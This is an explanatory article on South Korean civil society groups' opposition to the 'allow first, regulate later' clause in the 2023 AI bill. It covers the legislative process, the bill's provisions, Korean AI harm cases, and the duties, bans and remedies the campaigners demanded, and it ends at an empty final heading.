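# Korean civil society's opposition to the "allow first, regulate later" principle in the 2023 AI bill

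## What was the 2023 AI bill, and who opposed it?

The Act on Fostering the AI Industry and Establishing a Foundation for Trustworthy AI was a bill before South Korea's National Assembly in 2023. It merged proposals by several members and would have been the country's first general law on artificial intelligence. Most of the bill dealt with support for the AI industry. It also adopted the principle of "allow first, regulate later" (*useon heoyong, sahu gyuje*), under which companies may develop and release new AI freely and the state intervenes only after a problem appears.

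Korean civil society organisations opposed the bill. They wanted an AI law that would require companies to control the risks of their systems and would give people harmed by those systems a remedy. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD, in Korean Chamyeo Yeondae), a civic watchdog, belongs to the coalition that has argued for this. The bill lapsed, as the law firm Hwawoo noted in *AI 컴플라이언스와 거버넌스* (2024), a briefing on AI compliance. The next Assembly passed a different law, the AI Basic Act, which has been in force since 22 January 2026.

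The "allow first, regulate later" principle was government policy before it appeared in the bill, according to Byoung-il Oh, president of the digital rights group Jinbonet. In an article for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), of which Jinbonet is a member, Oh traced the approach to the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, which Korean ministries jointly released on 17 December 2019. In Oh's reading, the strategy relied mainly on a code of ethics by which companies would regulate themselves because it had already adopted this approach.

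The Ministry of Science and ICT, which both promotes the AI industry and leads on AI law, issued ethical standards in December 2020 with ten requirements, including human rights, privacy, accountability and safety. In February 2022 it added a checklist and a developers' guide, both voluntary, according to *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향* (2023), a survey of AI bills and policy by the law firm Shin & Kim. The firm linked the government's preference for promotion to a worry that, with the United States and China ahead, a law built around regulation might put Korea's "AI sovereignty" at risk.

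### How a bill passes the National Assembly

A bill on AI goes to the Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee (the science committee), where a small bill-review subcommittee reads it in detail. If the subcommittee approves the text, the full committee votes on it. The bill then goes to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee (the legislation committee), which reviews other committees' bills, and finally to the plenary, where the whole Assembly votes.

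A bill's final steps in the Assembly can follow each other within days. Shin & Kim's *Policy and Law Report Vol.174* (2023) gives the Assembly calendar for the week of 20 February 2023. A subcommittee of the legislation committee was to read other committees' bills on Wednesday, the full committee was to take them up on Thursday, and the plenary was to vote on Friday.

The AI Basic Act later went from subcommittee to plenary approval in five weeks. The science committee's subcommittee approved it on 21 November 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*. The legislation committee approved it on 17 December, as the same paper reported in *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, and the plenary did so on 26 December.

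Disputes over other matters can delay a bill. The science committee has a separate subcommittee for ICT and broadcasting bills. Asia Business Daily's *Disruption in the Science and ICT Committee's Bill Subcommittee on the 20th* reports that a clash between the ruling and opposition parties, partly over public broadcasting, disrupted one of that subcommittee's sittings and delayed the ICT items on its agenda.

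When several members file bills on one subject, the committee usually considers them together. The subcommittee drafts a single text, and the full committee adopts it as its own "alternative" (*daean*) in place of the originals. The AI Basic Act combined 19 bills this way, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Bill on Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust-Based Foundations*. Until the full committee adopts it, a merged text is a working draft with no bill number, and it can be hard for outsiders to follow.

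Oh writes that the 2023 bill combined several lawmakers' bills, that the committee discussed it in early 2023, and that the Science Ministry took part in the consultations.

### What the bill contained

Digital Policy Alert summarizes the merged text in *Act Fostering the AI Industry and Establishing a Foundation for Trustworthy AI*, an entry in an online tracker of digital regulation. Developers could have built AI systems without prior government approval. A Basic Plan for AI and an AI Committee would have guided the country's AI development. To increase trust, the bill set out ethical principles and requirements for "high-risk AI", with criteria that included safety and a direct connection to human beings.

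More detail is available about a bill with almost the same title, no. 18726, which members filed on 7 December 2022. Shin & Kim classed it as a promotion law. It would have written the allow-first principle into statute for both research and the launch of services. It would also have required businesses that deal in high-risk-area AI to give advance notice that such AI was in use and to take measures to make it trustworthy. Its title and contents make it the most likely model for the merged text, but the firm does not mention the merger, so the two duties may have changed when the bills were combined.

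"High-risk-area AI" is a category peculiar to these Korean bills. It covers AI by the field of its use. The 2023 list of fields is not on record here in full, but the bills that members filed in 2024 give a good idea of it. Four organisations compared those bills in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), a joint civil society opinion: the digital committee of the lawyers' group Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, Jinbonet and PSPD. Eight of the eleven bills defined the category in similar terms. A typical list ran as follows:

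- the supply of energy and drinking water
- health care and medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- the analysis of biometric data in criminal investigation and arrest
- hiring, loan screening and other judgments with a serious effect on a person's rights and duties
- the operation of transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect citizens, such as eligibility for a service
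- other uses that a presidential decree might add

The sources seem to disagree about how strong the bill's duties were. Shin & Kim list notice and trust measures in the December 2022 bill, whereas Oh writes that the merged bill contained no obligations or penalties to make providers control the risks of AI, and no remedy for people who suffer harm. In 2024 the four groups observed that the trust measures in the later bills were written as duties, but had little content and no penalty, so they would have almost no practical effect. If the 2023 text took the same form, that could explain why Shin & Kim, a law firm, recorded duties while Oh, a campaigner, saw no meaningful ones.

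Members of the same Assembly were meanwhile filing narrower bills with firmer obligations. Shin & Kim list three from one week in February 2023:

- On 14 February Kim Hong-gul and colleagues proposed that online services report their AI-based recommendation systems to the Korea Communications Commission and bear responsibility for correcting malfunctions.
- On 17 February Park Kwang-on and colleagues proposed that employers tell job applicants in advance about any AI assessment and how its algorithm works, and have a specialised body inspect the technology for bias at regular intervals.
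- On 20 February Kim Young-bae and colleagues proposed that the data protection authority be able to demand an AI company's algorithm after a leak of personal data. The sponsors had put the question of what was wrong with AI to ChatGPT, and cited its answer in their reasons.

An AI Responsibility Act followed on 28 February, with duties for AI businesses in general and for those that use high-risk AI. The Assembly therefore had other models to consider while the science committee worked on the merged bill.

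### The vote of 14 February 2023

Digital Policy Alert records that the merged bill passed the science committee on 14 February 2023, but the same entry lists its status that day as "under deliberation". It is therefore unclear whether the full committee voted or only its bill-review subcommittee.

Several pieces of evidence suggest that the subcommittee, not the full committee, held the February vote. The tracker's committee labels are unreliable: its entry on the AI Basic Act lists the vote of 17 December 2024 under the science committee, but Asia Business Daily reported it as a vote of the legislation committee. Oh, writing about a year after the February vote, says only that the committee "discussed" the merged bill and describes the Assembly as still debating it. Shin & Kim's survey of the main AI bills at the end of June 2023 lists the December 2022 bill under its own number and no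 committee alternative, although a vote of the full committee should have produced one.

None of this is conclusive. The science committee's minutes would settle the matter, but searches have found neither the minutes nor a press report from that day. Shin & Kim's calendar for the following week lists no sitting of the committee.

The bill's opponents had more room to change it if the vote was by a subcommittee, because the full science committee could still rewrite or drop a clause. After a vote of the full committee, two stages would have remained, including review by the legislation committee, which mainly checks other committees' bills for legal consistency and wording.

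### The organisations

The four Korean civil society groups behind the 2024 opinion differ in focus. PSPD is a general watchdog whose interests extend well beyond technology. Jinbonet, the Korean Progressive Network, works on free speech, privacy and other rights in the information society. Minbyun is an association of lawyers whose digital information committee handles such issues. The Institute for Digital Rights is a specialist body.

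Their concern with AI grew out of cases in Korea. Jinbonet collected some of these in a research report, and Oh retells the main ones. Lee Luda, a chatbot launched in December 2020, produced hate speech about women, disabled people, sexual minorities and Black people, and the data protection authority penalised its maker for breaking privacy law. The Ministry of Justice and the Science Ministry gave a private company facial recognition data on 170 million Koreans and foreigners, without their consent, to upgrade airport immigration checks. Public institutions adopted AI recruitment systems without properly verifying their performance. In February 2023, the month of the disputed vote, the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined the platform company Kakao for manipulating its taxi-dispatch algorithm to favour its own taxis.

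The regulators in the Lee Luda and Kakao cases acted under existing privacy and competition law. Oh complains that no comparable law covered the other cases. No rule required a public institution to check an AI system for biased data before using it, or to keep records that would let someone trace a fault later.

The demand for an AI law is older than the 2023 bill. On 24 May 2021, some eighteen months before the release of ChatGPT, 120 organisations published a joint declaration, which Oh summarises, demanding that AI policy protect human rights, safety and democracy. They called on the state to make AI comply with human rights and existing law, and to pass an AI act with four elements:

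- a national system for supervising AI
- transparency and participation
- assessment and control of the risks of AI
- a mechanism for redress when AI violates someone's rights

The groups also urged the National Human Rights Commission of Korea, a state body whose opinions on bills are not binding, to take an active part in regulating AI. The commission issued guidelines on human rights in the development and use of AI on 11 May 2022, and Jinbonet activists took part in the research behind them. By the time the merged bill reached the science committee, the coalition's list of demands was almost two years old.

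### The statements of 2023

The record is weakest for 2023, the year of the bill. Web searches have not found the text of any joint statement against it from that year, and the archives of PSPD, Jinbonet and Minbyun, where such texts would most likely be, have not yet been searched. The titles, dates, signatories and addressees of those statements are therefore unknown, including whether PSPD signed any particular one.

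The remaining evidence is later testimony from the campaigners. Oh writes that Korean civil society was "vehemently opposed" to the bill, but names no statement or signatory. The four groups, including PSPD, wrote in October 2024 that the previous Assembly had deleted the allow-first clause because civil society had objected to it. That Assembly sat until May 2024, so the objections date from the period of the 2023 bill. The groups have an interest in claiming credit, and they do not say who objected or exactly when.

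The coalition also worked on its own bill in 2023. Jinbonet and other digital rights groups wrote a draft and presented it to a wider group of activists and experts on 22 November, at a forum that APC funded. They planned to submit it to the Assembly to be elected in April 2024, because they expected the sitting one to run out of time. In May 2024, before the AI summit in Seoul, Minbyun's digital committee released a joint comment, *인공지능의 위험성으로부터 시민의 안전과 인권을 보호하기 위한 견고한 국제규범* (2024), which called for robust international rules to protect citizens from the dangers of AI.

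| Date | Text or event | Known signatories or organisers | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2021 | Declaration on AI policy | 120 organisations; individual names not located | Not located |
| 2023 | Statements against the merged bill | Not located | Not located |
| 22 November 2023 | Forum on a civil society AI bill | Jinbonet and other digital rights groups | The next National Assembly |
| 20 May 2024 | Joint comment before the AI Seoul Summit | Minbyun's digital committee; other names not located | The Korean and other governments |
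| 31 October 2024 | Joint opinion on eleven AI bills | Minbyun's digital committee, Institute for Digital Rights, Jinbonet, PSPD | The government and the National Assembly |

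## What did "allow first, regulate later" mean, and why did the groups object?

According to Shin & Kim's summary of the December 2022 bill, the allow-first clause would have let companies research AI and launch services by default, with regulation only after a problem arose. BSA, a trade association of software companies such as Microsoft and IBM, said it understood that bill to be the basis of the merged text in an opinion it sent to the science committee and the Science Ministry on 13 February 2023, the day before the disputed vote (BSA, 2023). *A Tough Balancing Act*, a history of AI governance in Korea (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), confirms that the principle carried over into the merged bill.

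### The clause and its legal force

Do Hyun Park and colleagues paraphrase the clause as preferring to permit AI and deal with adverse effects later rather than block its deployment in advance. They trace its wording to Article 5-2 of the Framework Act on Administrative Regulation of 2018, a general statute on how the state regulates. The principle was therefore already in Korean law, and the bill would have restated it for AI. None of these sources quotes the clause or gives its article number in the bill.

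Sangchul Park's law review article on the AI Basic Act, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), calls the clause a "declaratory provision". Such a provision states a principle but creates no enforceable right and no penalty for ignoring it. If that is correct, the clause alone would not have stopped the Assembly or a ministry from imposing duties before launch. The December 2022 bill itself imposed one, a duty to notify users. Another bill from 2023 combined the allow-first principle with criminal penalties for prohibited AI, which Do Hyun Park and colleagues find incongruous.

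The clause could still have mattered in practice. The bill left several decisions to the government, and officials choosing between a stricter and a looser rule would have had a statutory reason to choose the looser one. BSA's opinion quotes or describes some of the articles concerned, as they stood in the December 2022 bill:

| Provision | Content | Whom it would have bound |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-first clause | Companies may develop and launch AI by default; the state regulates if a problem arises | Nobody directly, if it was declaratory |
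| Article 2 | Lists the fields of high-risk-area AI; a presidential decree may add more | Nobody directly; the government decides on additions |
| Article 25 | The Science Ministry may support voluntary testing and certification | Nobody; companies choose whether to take part |
| Article 26 | A company may ask the Science Minister whether its system is high-risk-area AI | The minister, who must answer |
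| Article 27 | A provider tells users in advance that a product relies on high-risk-area AI | Companies |

The summaries mention no exception in the clause for life, safety or rights, although the full text may have had one. The December 2022 bill addressed those interests through its high-risk category, which Article 2 defined as AI in a listed field that could seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The list matched the typical 2024 list, except that it lacked transport systems and decisions by public bodies.

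### Policy before the bill

Korean officials favoured this approach before they had a separate AI policy. According to Do Hyun Park and colleagues, the government began planning for "intelligent information technologies" in 2016, and policymakers in those years worried more about early regulation stifling innovation than about the trustworthiness of AI. They describe the 2019 National Strategy more mildly than Oh does, saying that it called for standards of trustworthy AI in line with global norms without specifying what those standards should contain.

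The ethical standards of December 2020 were more explicit. Their stated aims included "creating a self-regulatory environment" for industry and sparing "companies pursuing legitimate profits" any unfair burden. The ten requirements resembled guidelines from other countries, but in the view of Park and colleagues, the Korean standards differed by making the growth of the AI industry a primary goal.

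The Lee Luda scandal broke within weeks. It led the government to put more weight on trustworthy AI, but officials still preferred self-regulation to binding rules. That preference outlasted the protests against the 2023 bill. *South Korea*, a commentary by Park, Chae and Mok of the law firm Lee & Ko, again noted the government's preference for self-regulation in the AI industry when the Science Ministry presented a Digital Bill of Rights to the cabinet in September 2023.

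One of the bills that the Assembly merged was stricter. This 2021 bill on algorithms and AI would have placed specific duties on developers and businesses and given rights to users of high-risk AI. The December 2022 bill kept the idea of high-risk AI but softened the duties and added the allow-first clause.

### The objection

Sangchul Park cites a joint press release against the merged bill, dated 9 March 2023, from the Citizens' Coalition for Economic Justice and other groups. PSPD carried it on its website. At an emergency press conference, the groups opposed "a bill focused solely on promoting the AI industry" and called on the science committee to re-examine the whole text. They made this demand more than three weeks after the February vote, which suggests that only the subcommittee had voted and the full committee still had the bill.

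Campaigners explained their reasoning more fully in Oh's article for APC and in APC's *Controversial Cases on AI in Republic of Korea*, a summary of Jinbonet's research. If the state acts only after a problem appears, somebody has to be harmed first. Somebody also has to notice the harm, which is difficult when a company or public body uses AI out of public view. In a 2026 interview, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*, Jang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights warned that the harms of AI may still look fragmented. The foundation's introduction lists hiring, welfare and finance among the areas where AI operates invisibly.

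Finally, a regulator who steps in later needs test results and records as proof, but Oh complained that no law required anyone to produce them. On this argument, later regulation cannot work unless some duties apply earlier.

Suppose, for example, that a company buys software to score video interviews, and the developer trained it on the company's past hires. Most of them attended universities in Seoul, so the software gives lower scores to graduates of regional universities. Under the allow-first default, neither firm has to test for this before the company uses the software. A rejected applicant learns only that someone else got the job. The pattern would show up across thousands of applicants' scores, but only the two firms have them.

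Suppose one applicant complains anyway, two years later. By then the developer has replaced the model and the company has deleted the old scores, because no rule required either to keep anything. The regulator cannot tell whether the software's bias or the applicant's answers led to the rejection. Even a finding of bias would come too late for most of the people who missed out on a job.

The December 2022 bill would have changed little in this example. Hiring was on its list, so Article 27 would have required advance notice. But the notice would have gone to the "user", whom Article 2 defined as a person who receives an AI product or service. That could have meant the company that bought the software.

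Existing law offered the applicant some help. According to APC's summary, a 2023 amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act lets people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or ask for an explanation of it. But a company could argue that its decision was not fully automated if its staff made the final choice from the software's ranking. Discrimination law also had gaps, because Korea has laws against discrimination by sex, disability and age but no comprehensive anti-discrimination law, although people have long faced discrimination based on education and region.

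The same summary describes a real fault that went unnoticed. In 2023 police ticketed a taxi driver for going 142 km/h, although the taxi's top speed was 110 km/h. A media investigation found that the automated equipment had measured the car in the next lane. Police had been using the equipment for two years, so it may have produced other wrong tickets. This driver could show that the reading was impossible, but someone with a faster car would have had a much harder time disputing it.

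### The Korean cases

The four cases that campaigners cite most often support the objection to different degrees. Lee Luda, a chatbot launched in December 2020, is the best example for those who favour later regulation. It gained hundreds of thousands of users within a month. The data protection authority opened an investigation in January 2021 and had imposed fines and corrective measures on the developer, ScatterLab, by April.

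The authority found that ScatterLab had collected people's messages through its other services and used them to train the chatbot without proper consent. ScatterLab could not rely on an exemption for scientific research, partly because it had not done enough to disguise the identities of the people in the messages. The company scrapped the model and released a new version in October 2022, with a system to detect abusive language. Do Hyun Park and colleagues describe the case as the first in which Korean authorities treated a failure of AI governance as a breach of existing law. The case also led other technology companies to review their practices.

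But the violations concerned personal data, not the hate speech that caused much of the public outcry. The case was also unusually easy to detect, because Lee Luda's remarks appeared on users' screens and the users could publish them. An applicant whom software has ranked too low has no similar evidence to show.

The Korea Fair Trade Commission also used existing law, in this case competition law, when it fined Kakao in February 2023. Such cases can take years. In 2020 the commission fined the web portal Naver 26.6 billion won for favouring its own products in shopping search results, the first time it had applied the Fair Trade Act to an online platform's manipulation of an algorithm. Naver sued, and the case was still before the Supreme Court in 2023. According to APC's summary, investigations of algorithms usually take a long time and violations are difficult to prove.

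AI recruitment is the best example of what the groups objected to, but there is little evidence of harm. Public institutions adopted these systems partly in response to corruption in hiring, and the pandemic made remote assessment more attractive. According to Oh, the institutions have no data on how well the systems perform, and it is an open question whether the systems that private companies use discriminate by gender, region or education. The case shows the lack of testing that the groups complained about, but it does not show that the software treated anyone unfairly.

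The problem extends beyond hiring. APC and Jinbonet (2025) found that public institutions were using chatbots, security monitoring and automated administration without integrated management or clear guidelines.

A clause about companies' freedom to launch products has little bearing on the airport case, because the state itself caused the alleged harm. But the case does raise doubts about the Science Ministry, which was one of the two ministries that handed over the facial data and would also have been the lead ministry under the AI law.

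Existing law could sometimes prevent harm as well, at least where a system depended on personal data. In 2019 the city of Seoul planned "robot investigators" that would collect tens of thousands of online posts and check them for signs of crime. The city stopped after the data protection authority judged the collection illegal.

The bill's safeguards would not have covered most of the disputed systems. Of the four main cases, only recruitment clearly fell within the fields listed in the December 2022 bill. The list did not include social chatbots or taxi-dispatch algorithms. It covered biometric data only in criminal investigation and arrest, so it left out the airport project, which involved immigration checks. Unless a decree or the merged text added these fields, the allow-first default would have applied to the other three cases without even a duty of notice.

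### The case for the clause

Searches have found no statement from 2023 in which the Science Ministry or the bill's sponsors defend the clause itself, so their case has to come from broader statements about AI policy. Before the AI Basic Act passed, the ministry described its approach as "balancing facilitation and regulation", according to Sangchul Park. When the law took effect in January 2026, the ministry spoke of "minimum necessary regulation". Park adds that ministry officials said informally that their main aim was a legal basis for promoting AI, and that they included rules because they needed the support of civic groups and progressive lawmakers.

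The economic argument was about timing and foreign competition. Besides the government's worry about "AI sovereignty", Oh reports that Korean industry and conservative media argued that the European Union was regulating AI because it had fallen behind, so Korea had no reason to hurry. This is an opponent's account, but Korean companies did ask for light rules. The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024) reports that Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research institute, proposed a minimal set of standards at a hearing in September 2024.

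BSA's main concern was legal certainty. It warned that a binding law could unintentionally hold back a fast-moving technology, and asked the Assembly to allow enough time for discussion. It also wanted the bill to distinguish between companies that develop AI and companies that use it, so that each would know which duties applied to it. BSA did not comment on the allow-first clause. Despite the clause, companies criticised the merged bill because they considered its requirements for high-risk AI too strict, according to Do Hyun Park and colleagues.

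Sangchul Park makes a more principled argument for relying on existing law. He argues that the harms of AI differ from one field to another and are often hard to separate from older problems in the same field, such as discrimination in hiring. A single law for all AI may therefore duplicate existing rules or impose unsuitable ones. Park advised the Science Ministry in 2021 against copying the European model for similar reasons. However, his argument also applies to the 2023 bill, which was itself a general AI law.

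Oh responds to the economic argument by saying that Korean industry had used the same reasoning against privacy rules and the regulation of large platforms. APC's summary goes further, calling support for the domestic industry a pretext for deregulation. Neither side offers evidence of what obligations imposed in advance would have cost Korean companies. According to Do Hyun Park and colleagues, regulation can encourage innovation by building trust or discourage it by raising costs, depending on the country and the market.

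There were options between full freedom and prior approval of every system. In June 2023 Ko Hak-soo, the head of the data protection authority, proposed rules that varied with risk and relied on general principles. Shin & Kim report that companies would have had to do their best to prevent violations of people's rights both before and after launch. In August the Human Rights Commission recommended removing the clause and asked for human rights impact assessments. BSA, which represents some of the world's largest software companies, had already recommended impact assessments in February as a more flexible alternative to certification and a way to find harmful bias. This was a form of the checking that campaigners wanted, although BSA did not say whether the law should require it.

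## What protections did the groups say were missing?

The groups also objected to what the bill left out, so deleting the allow-first clause would not have settled the dispute. They wanted human rights impact assessments in addition to the duties, penalties and remedies that Oh found missing. Jang Yeo-kyung recalls the demand for assessments in *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026), an interview with Kim Seong-i of the People's Health Institute about the rights of people affected by AI.

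The groups made these arguments most fully in their joint opinion of 31 October 2024. That opinion concerns eleven bills in the next Assembly, so it shows how the groups reasoned but not what they wrote in 2023. The wording of the 2023 bill is also uncertain. Do Hyun Park and colleagues note in their 2024 article that the merged text was still not public when they wrote it.

### Prohibited AI

Some AI laws ban certain uses outright, whatever safeguards the provider offers. No summary of the 2023 bill mentions such a ban.

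The European Union's proposal did contain bans. The European Commission published it in April 2021, and the European Parliament adopted amendments on 14 June 2023, four months after the Korean committee's vote. Shin & Kim summarised the amended text in October 2023. It prohibited:

- techniques that work below a person's awareness, or deceive people, and so impair their decisions
- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a person or group
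- social scoring, which rates people and can lead to unfair treatment in settings unrelated to the original data
- real-time remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, in public spaces

Parliament also added bans on predicting crimes from people's past offences and personal traits, and on building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV. Companies that broke the bans would have faced fines of up to 40 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. In February 2023 Korean legislators could have copied the ban on social scoring, but Parliament had not yet adopted the ban on scraped face databases.

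In October 2024 the four groups cited real systems of these kinds, including social scoring in parts of China and the face database of the American company Clearview AI. They asked whether Korea, by not banning such systems, intended to allow them. They also responded to the argument, which their opinion does not attribute to anyone, that AI is at too early a stage for bans. The groups said that companies will resist a ban once they have built a product, and that letting them develop AI that the law might later prohibit would set the industry back.

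This is plausible, but the opinion gives no example of a company resisting a ban. Existing law also provided some of the same protection. The data protection authority had stopped Seoul's "robot investigators" and might also have objected to a scraped face database. With a ban, companies would have known in advance that such a database was prohibited.

Do Hyun Park and colleagues report that some scholars object to the European method itself. These scholars argue that a law that labels types of AI as prohibited or high-risk without enough evidence may regulate some systems too strictly and others too little.

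Only one of the eleven bills of 2024, filed by Kwon Chil-seung, had a category of prohibited AI. Park, Chae and Mok of Lee & Ko describe a bill that matches it. The bill they describe defined prohibited AI as a serious threat to human dignity or to peace and safety, and left the specific types to a decree. But the bill itself set out broad exceptions, including responding to requests from investigators and catching criminals. The four groups wanted the law to name the banned types and to give each one only the exceptions it needed.

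### Duties and penalties

Shin & Kim do not list the trust measures that the December 2022 bill required for high-risk-area AI. A bill that Jeong Jeom-sig filed in 2024 shows what such a clause could look like. It required businesses to:

- draw up and operate a risk management plan
- keep documents that show what they have done to make the AI trustworthy
- explain the system's results, its main criteria and its training data, as far as technically possible
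- draw up and operate a plan to protect users
- have people supervise the AI
- do whatever else the government's AI committee decided

The four groups found these duties vague. The bill did not say whether they fell on the company that develops a system or the one that uses it to provide a service. The duties also applied only where "technically possible", so a business could make important decisions with a system that nobody can explain, and it was unclear who would then be responsible.

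The groups proposed separate duties for companies that develop AI and companies that use it. Developers would have to check their training data, keep technical documents and logs, secure their systems and make them accessible to disabled people. Companies that use AI would have to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, report accidents and inform the people it affects. BSA, a software industry group, had asked the Assembly for a similar distinction in February 2023.

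The AI Responsibility Act, a separate bill of 28 February 2023 also known in English as the AI liability bill, already made the distinction. Digital Policy Alert's *Korea* (2023) contains a translation. The table compares the bill's duties for high-risk AI with the European Parliament's text and the groups' later demands.

| Duty | AI liability bill, February 2023 | European Parliament, June 2023 | Four groups, October 2024 |
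|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks | Yes, to life and physical safety | Yes | Yes, including a human rights impact assessment |
| Check the training data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keep records that allow a fault to be traced | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Have people supervise the system | Yes | Yes | Yes, as in most of the 2024 bills |
| Protect the system against cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Jang argues that regulators cannot judge a system properly without documents, and cites the case of the chatbot Lee Luda. According to Jang, the data protection authority asked the chatbot's developer how many children under 14 were in its data, and the company replied that it did not know because it did not record this. The authority was still able to penalise the company.

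The groups also wanted penalties, because they thought businesses would feel no pressure to carry out duties they could ignore without consequence. Two of the 2024 bills penalised anyone who misused the name of a planned AI policy centre, but none penalised a business for neglecting its duties on high-risk AI. Three bills let the science minister recommend that a business comply, which the groups welcomed, but they thought this would have limited effect without a penalty.

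According to the groups, the Science Ministry replied that penalties would need a social consensus. The groups dismissed this as an empty answer and asked whether the other provisions needed no consensus. But they conceded that the duties were too vague to punish anyone for breaching them, so the Assembly would first have to define them more precisely. They preferred a longer debate to a quick law with little effect.

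The groups were not alone in criticising the lack of sanctions. Do Hyun Park and colleagues cite a 2023 Human Rights Commission decision as an example of criticism of proposals that aim to prevent AI risks but omit the necessary sanctions. Vague wording may help explain why companies, by contrast, found the merged bill too strict, because it leaves companies unsure how much a duty will cost them and campaigners unsure whether it will protect anyone.

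The 2024 opinion also criticised the lists of high-risk fields for omitting, among other things, emotion recognition, the assessment of students, immigration checks, and AI used in courts or elections. The liability bill's list was wider than the December 2022 bill's. It included biometric recognition in general and AI used in immigration control, so it could have covered the airport project. But a presidential decree would have decided which systems in the listed fields counted as high-risk.

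### Users and affected persons

The people who use an AI system are often not the people it makes decisions about. In an example based on one in the October 2024 opinion, a welfare agency buys software to check whether applicants qualify for a benefit. The software marks one woman as ineligible, and the agency turns her down. The agency is the user of the software, while the woman, who may not know it exists, is an "affected person".

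The December 2022 bill gave her little protection, because the developer could have met its duty to give notice by informing only the agency. It is also unclear whether her case would have counted as high-risk, since the bill's list left out decisions by public bodies but included judgments that seriously affect a person's rights.

Jang distinguishes an affected person from a victim. Victims have to show that a system caused their harm, which is very difficult. Affected persons have rights before any harm occurs, simply because a system is making decisions about them. The claimant would need several such rights:

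- **Notice and explanation.** The agency tells her that it used AI and which facts counted against her, such as a salary she no longer earns.
- **Objection.** She can contest the result and correct the mistake.
- **Refusal.** She can ask the agency to decide without the software.
- **Complaint.** She can take the matter to a public authority if the agency does not respond.

Existing law offered part of this. Yang Seung-yeop's article on AI law and social security, *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), cites Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, which protects people's rights to consent and to know when AI uses their data. But the claimant could have faced the same obstacle as the rejected job applicant, because an official's final signature might have meant that the decision was not fully automated.

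Complaints could fail for other reasons. The Institute for Digital Rights complained to the Human Rights Commission about the chatbot Lee Luda, but the commission dismissed the case because Lee Luda was not human, according to Jang. People whose messages the developer had used without permission won compensation in court in August 2025, more than four years after the scandal.

The demand for remedies was older than the bill. The four groups pointed out that the UN Secretary-General had recommended in March 2020 that states provide remedies for harm caused by AI. The Consumers Union of Korea included relief for damage in its consumer bill of rights for the age of AI in November 2020. The EU proposal was a weaker model for remedies than for bans. *Civil society statement* (Aszódi, 2023), published for a coalition of European organisations on 19 April 2023, still called on the European Parliament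 to "empower people affected". The EU later added a chapter on remedies, and its final law lets people complain to a market surveillance authority and gives them a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions.

Companies have argued that explanations involve trade-offs. Jang recalls a Google representative saying at a 2019 conference in Seoul that anyone who wanted an accurate cancer diagnosis tool had to give up transparency. Companies also cite trade secrets. Jang accepts that publishing source code would expose these secrets and help few people, and proposes that a regulator or an independent expert examine the system instead. She also concedes that it is still unclear how an individual right to refuse would work in systems that process very large amounts of data.

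### What the AI liability bill offered

The liability bill went much further on rights than the December 2022 bill. It would have let users of high-risk AI ask for an explanation, object to the service or refuse it, and it would have required businesses to tell them about these rights.

A user who suspected unfair treatment could also have asked the business for the relevant data. If the business refused, the user could have turned to the Information and Communications Strategy Committee, an existing government body, which could have ordered the business to hand over the data within seven days. This would have helped with the problem campaigners described, that only the company has the evidence.

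The bill would also have made compensation easier to obtain. A business would have been liable for damage it caused to users by breaching its duties. To reduce or escape liability, it would have had to prove, for example, that the AI had not caused the damage or that the business had not been negligent.

A new committee would have mediated disputes and normally proposed a settlement within 60 days. Public institutions would have had to take part unless special circumstances prevented it. But either side could have rejected the settlement, and a party that did not answer within 15 days would have counted as rejecting it.

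The bill's main weakness was that it gave its rights to "users", defined as people who use products or services from an AI business. Anyone who provided a service with AI counted as such a business, so the welfare claimant could have argued that she was a user of the agency's service. A suspect whom the police profiled with AI would have had a much weaker argument. In 2024, the four groups raised this doubt about a very similar bill of the same name by Hwang Hee. They still preferred it on this point to the other ten bills, none of which gave users such rights. Mediation, however, would have been open to anyone with a dispute about AI.

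The liability bill was no stronger than the merged bill on bans and penalties. It did not name any prohibited uses of AI or set fines for businesses that breached their duties. It even let anyone develop or use AI by default, although the government would have had to restrict AI that was likely to harm people, without waiting for harm to occur.

### Supervision by the Science Ministry

The May 2021 declaration had asked for a national system to supervise AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, the merged bill's AI Committee was instead meant to guide AI development. The December 2022 bill let the science minister decide which systems counted as high-risk-area AI, so the same ministry would have both supported the industry and determined which companies had to meet the stricter duties.

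In October 2024 the four groups called for an independent authority to enforce the law, supervise companies and provide remedies. All eleven bills would have put the Science Ministry in charge. Most also included a committee under the president or the prime minister, but the groups expected the ministry to do the actual work. They argued that the ministry had favoured the industry and had shown neither expertise nor interest in safety and human rights. They noted that it had set aside about 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025, and that an older law already gave the state a basis for promoting new technology.

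The groups were also wary of industry bodies that some of the bills would have written into law, such as an AI promotion association and private self-regulation committees. They feared that these would become lobby groups and wanted any public money to go to teaching people about AI and their rights. They did support creating a state AI safety institute.

The groups' case is strongest where the ministry's two roles could conflict, as they would have in a complaint about the airport project. By contrast, the regulators that acted against Lee Luda's developer and Kakao were responsible for data protection and fair competition, not for promoting AI. The liability bill did not solve this problem either, because it placed its mediation committee under the Science Ministry.

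No reply from the ministry to this criticism is on record. One argument in the ministry's favour is that it already has technical knowledge that a new authority would have to build up. Jang, a critic of the ministry, accepts that it deals well with security threats and technical safety, but wants the Human Rights Commission to help assess AI's effects on human rights.

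## What happened to the clause and the demands after 2023?

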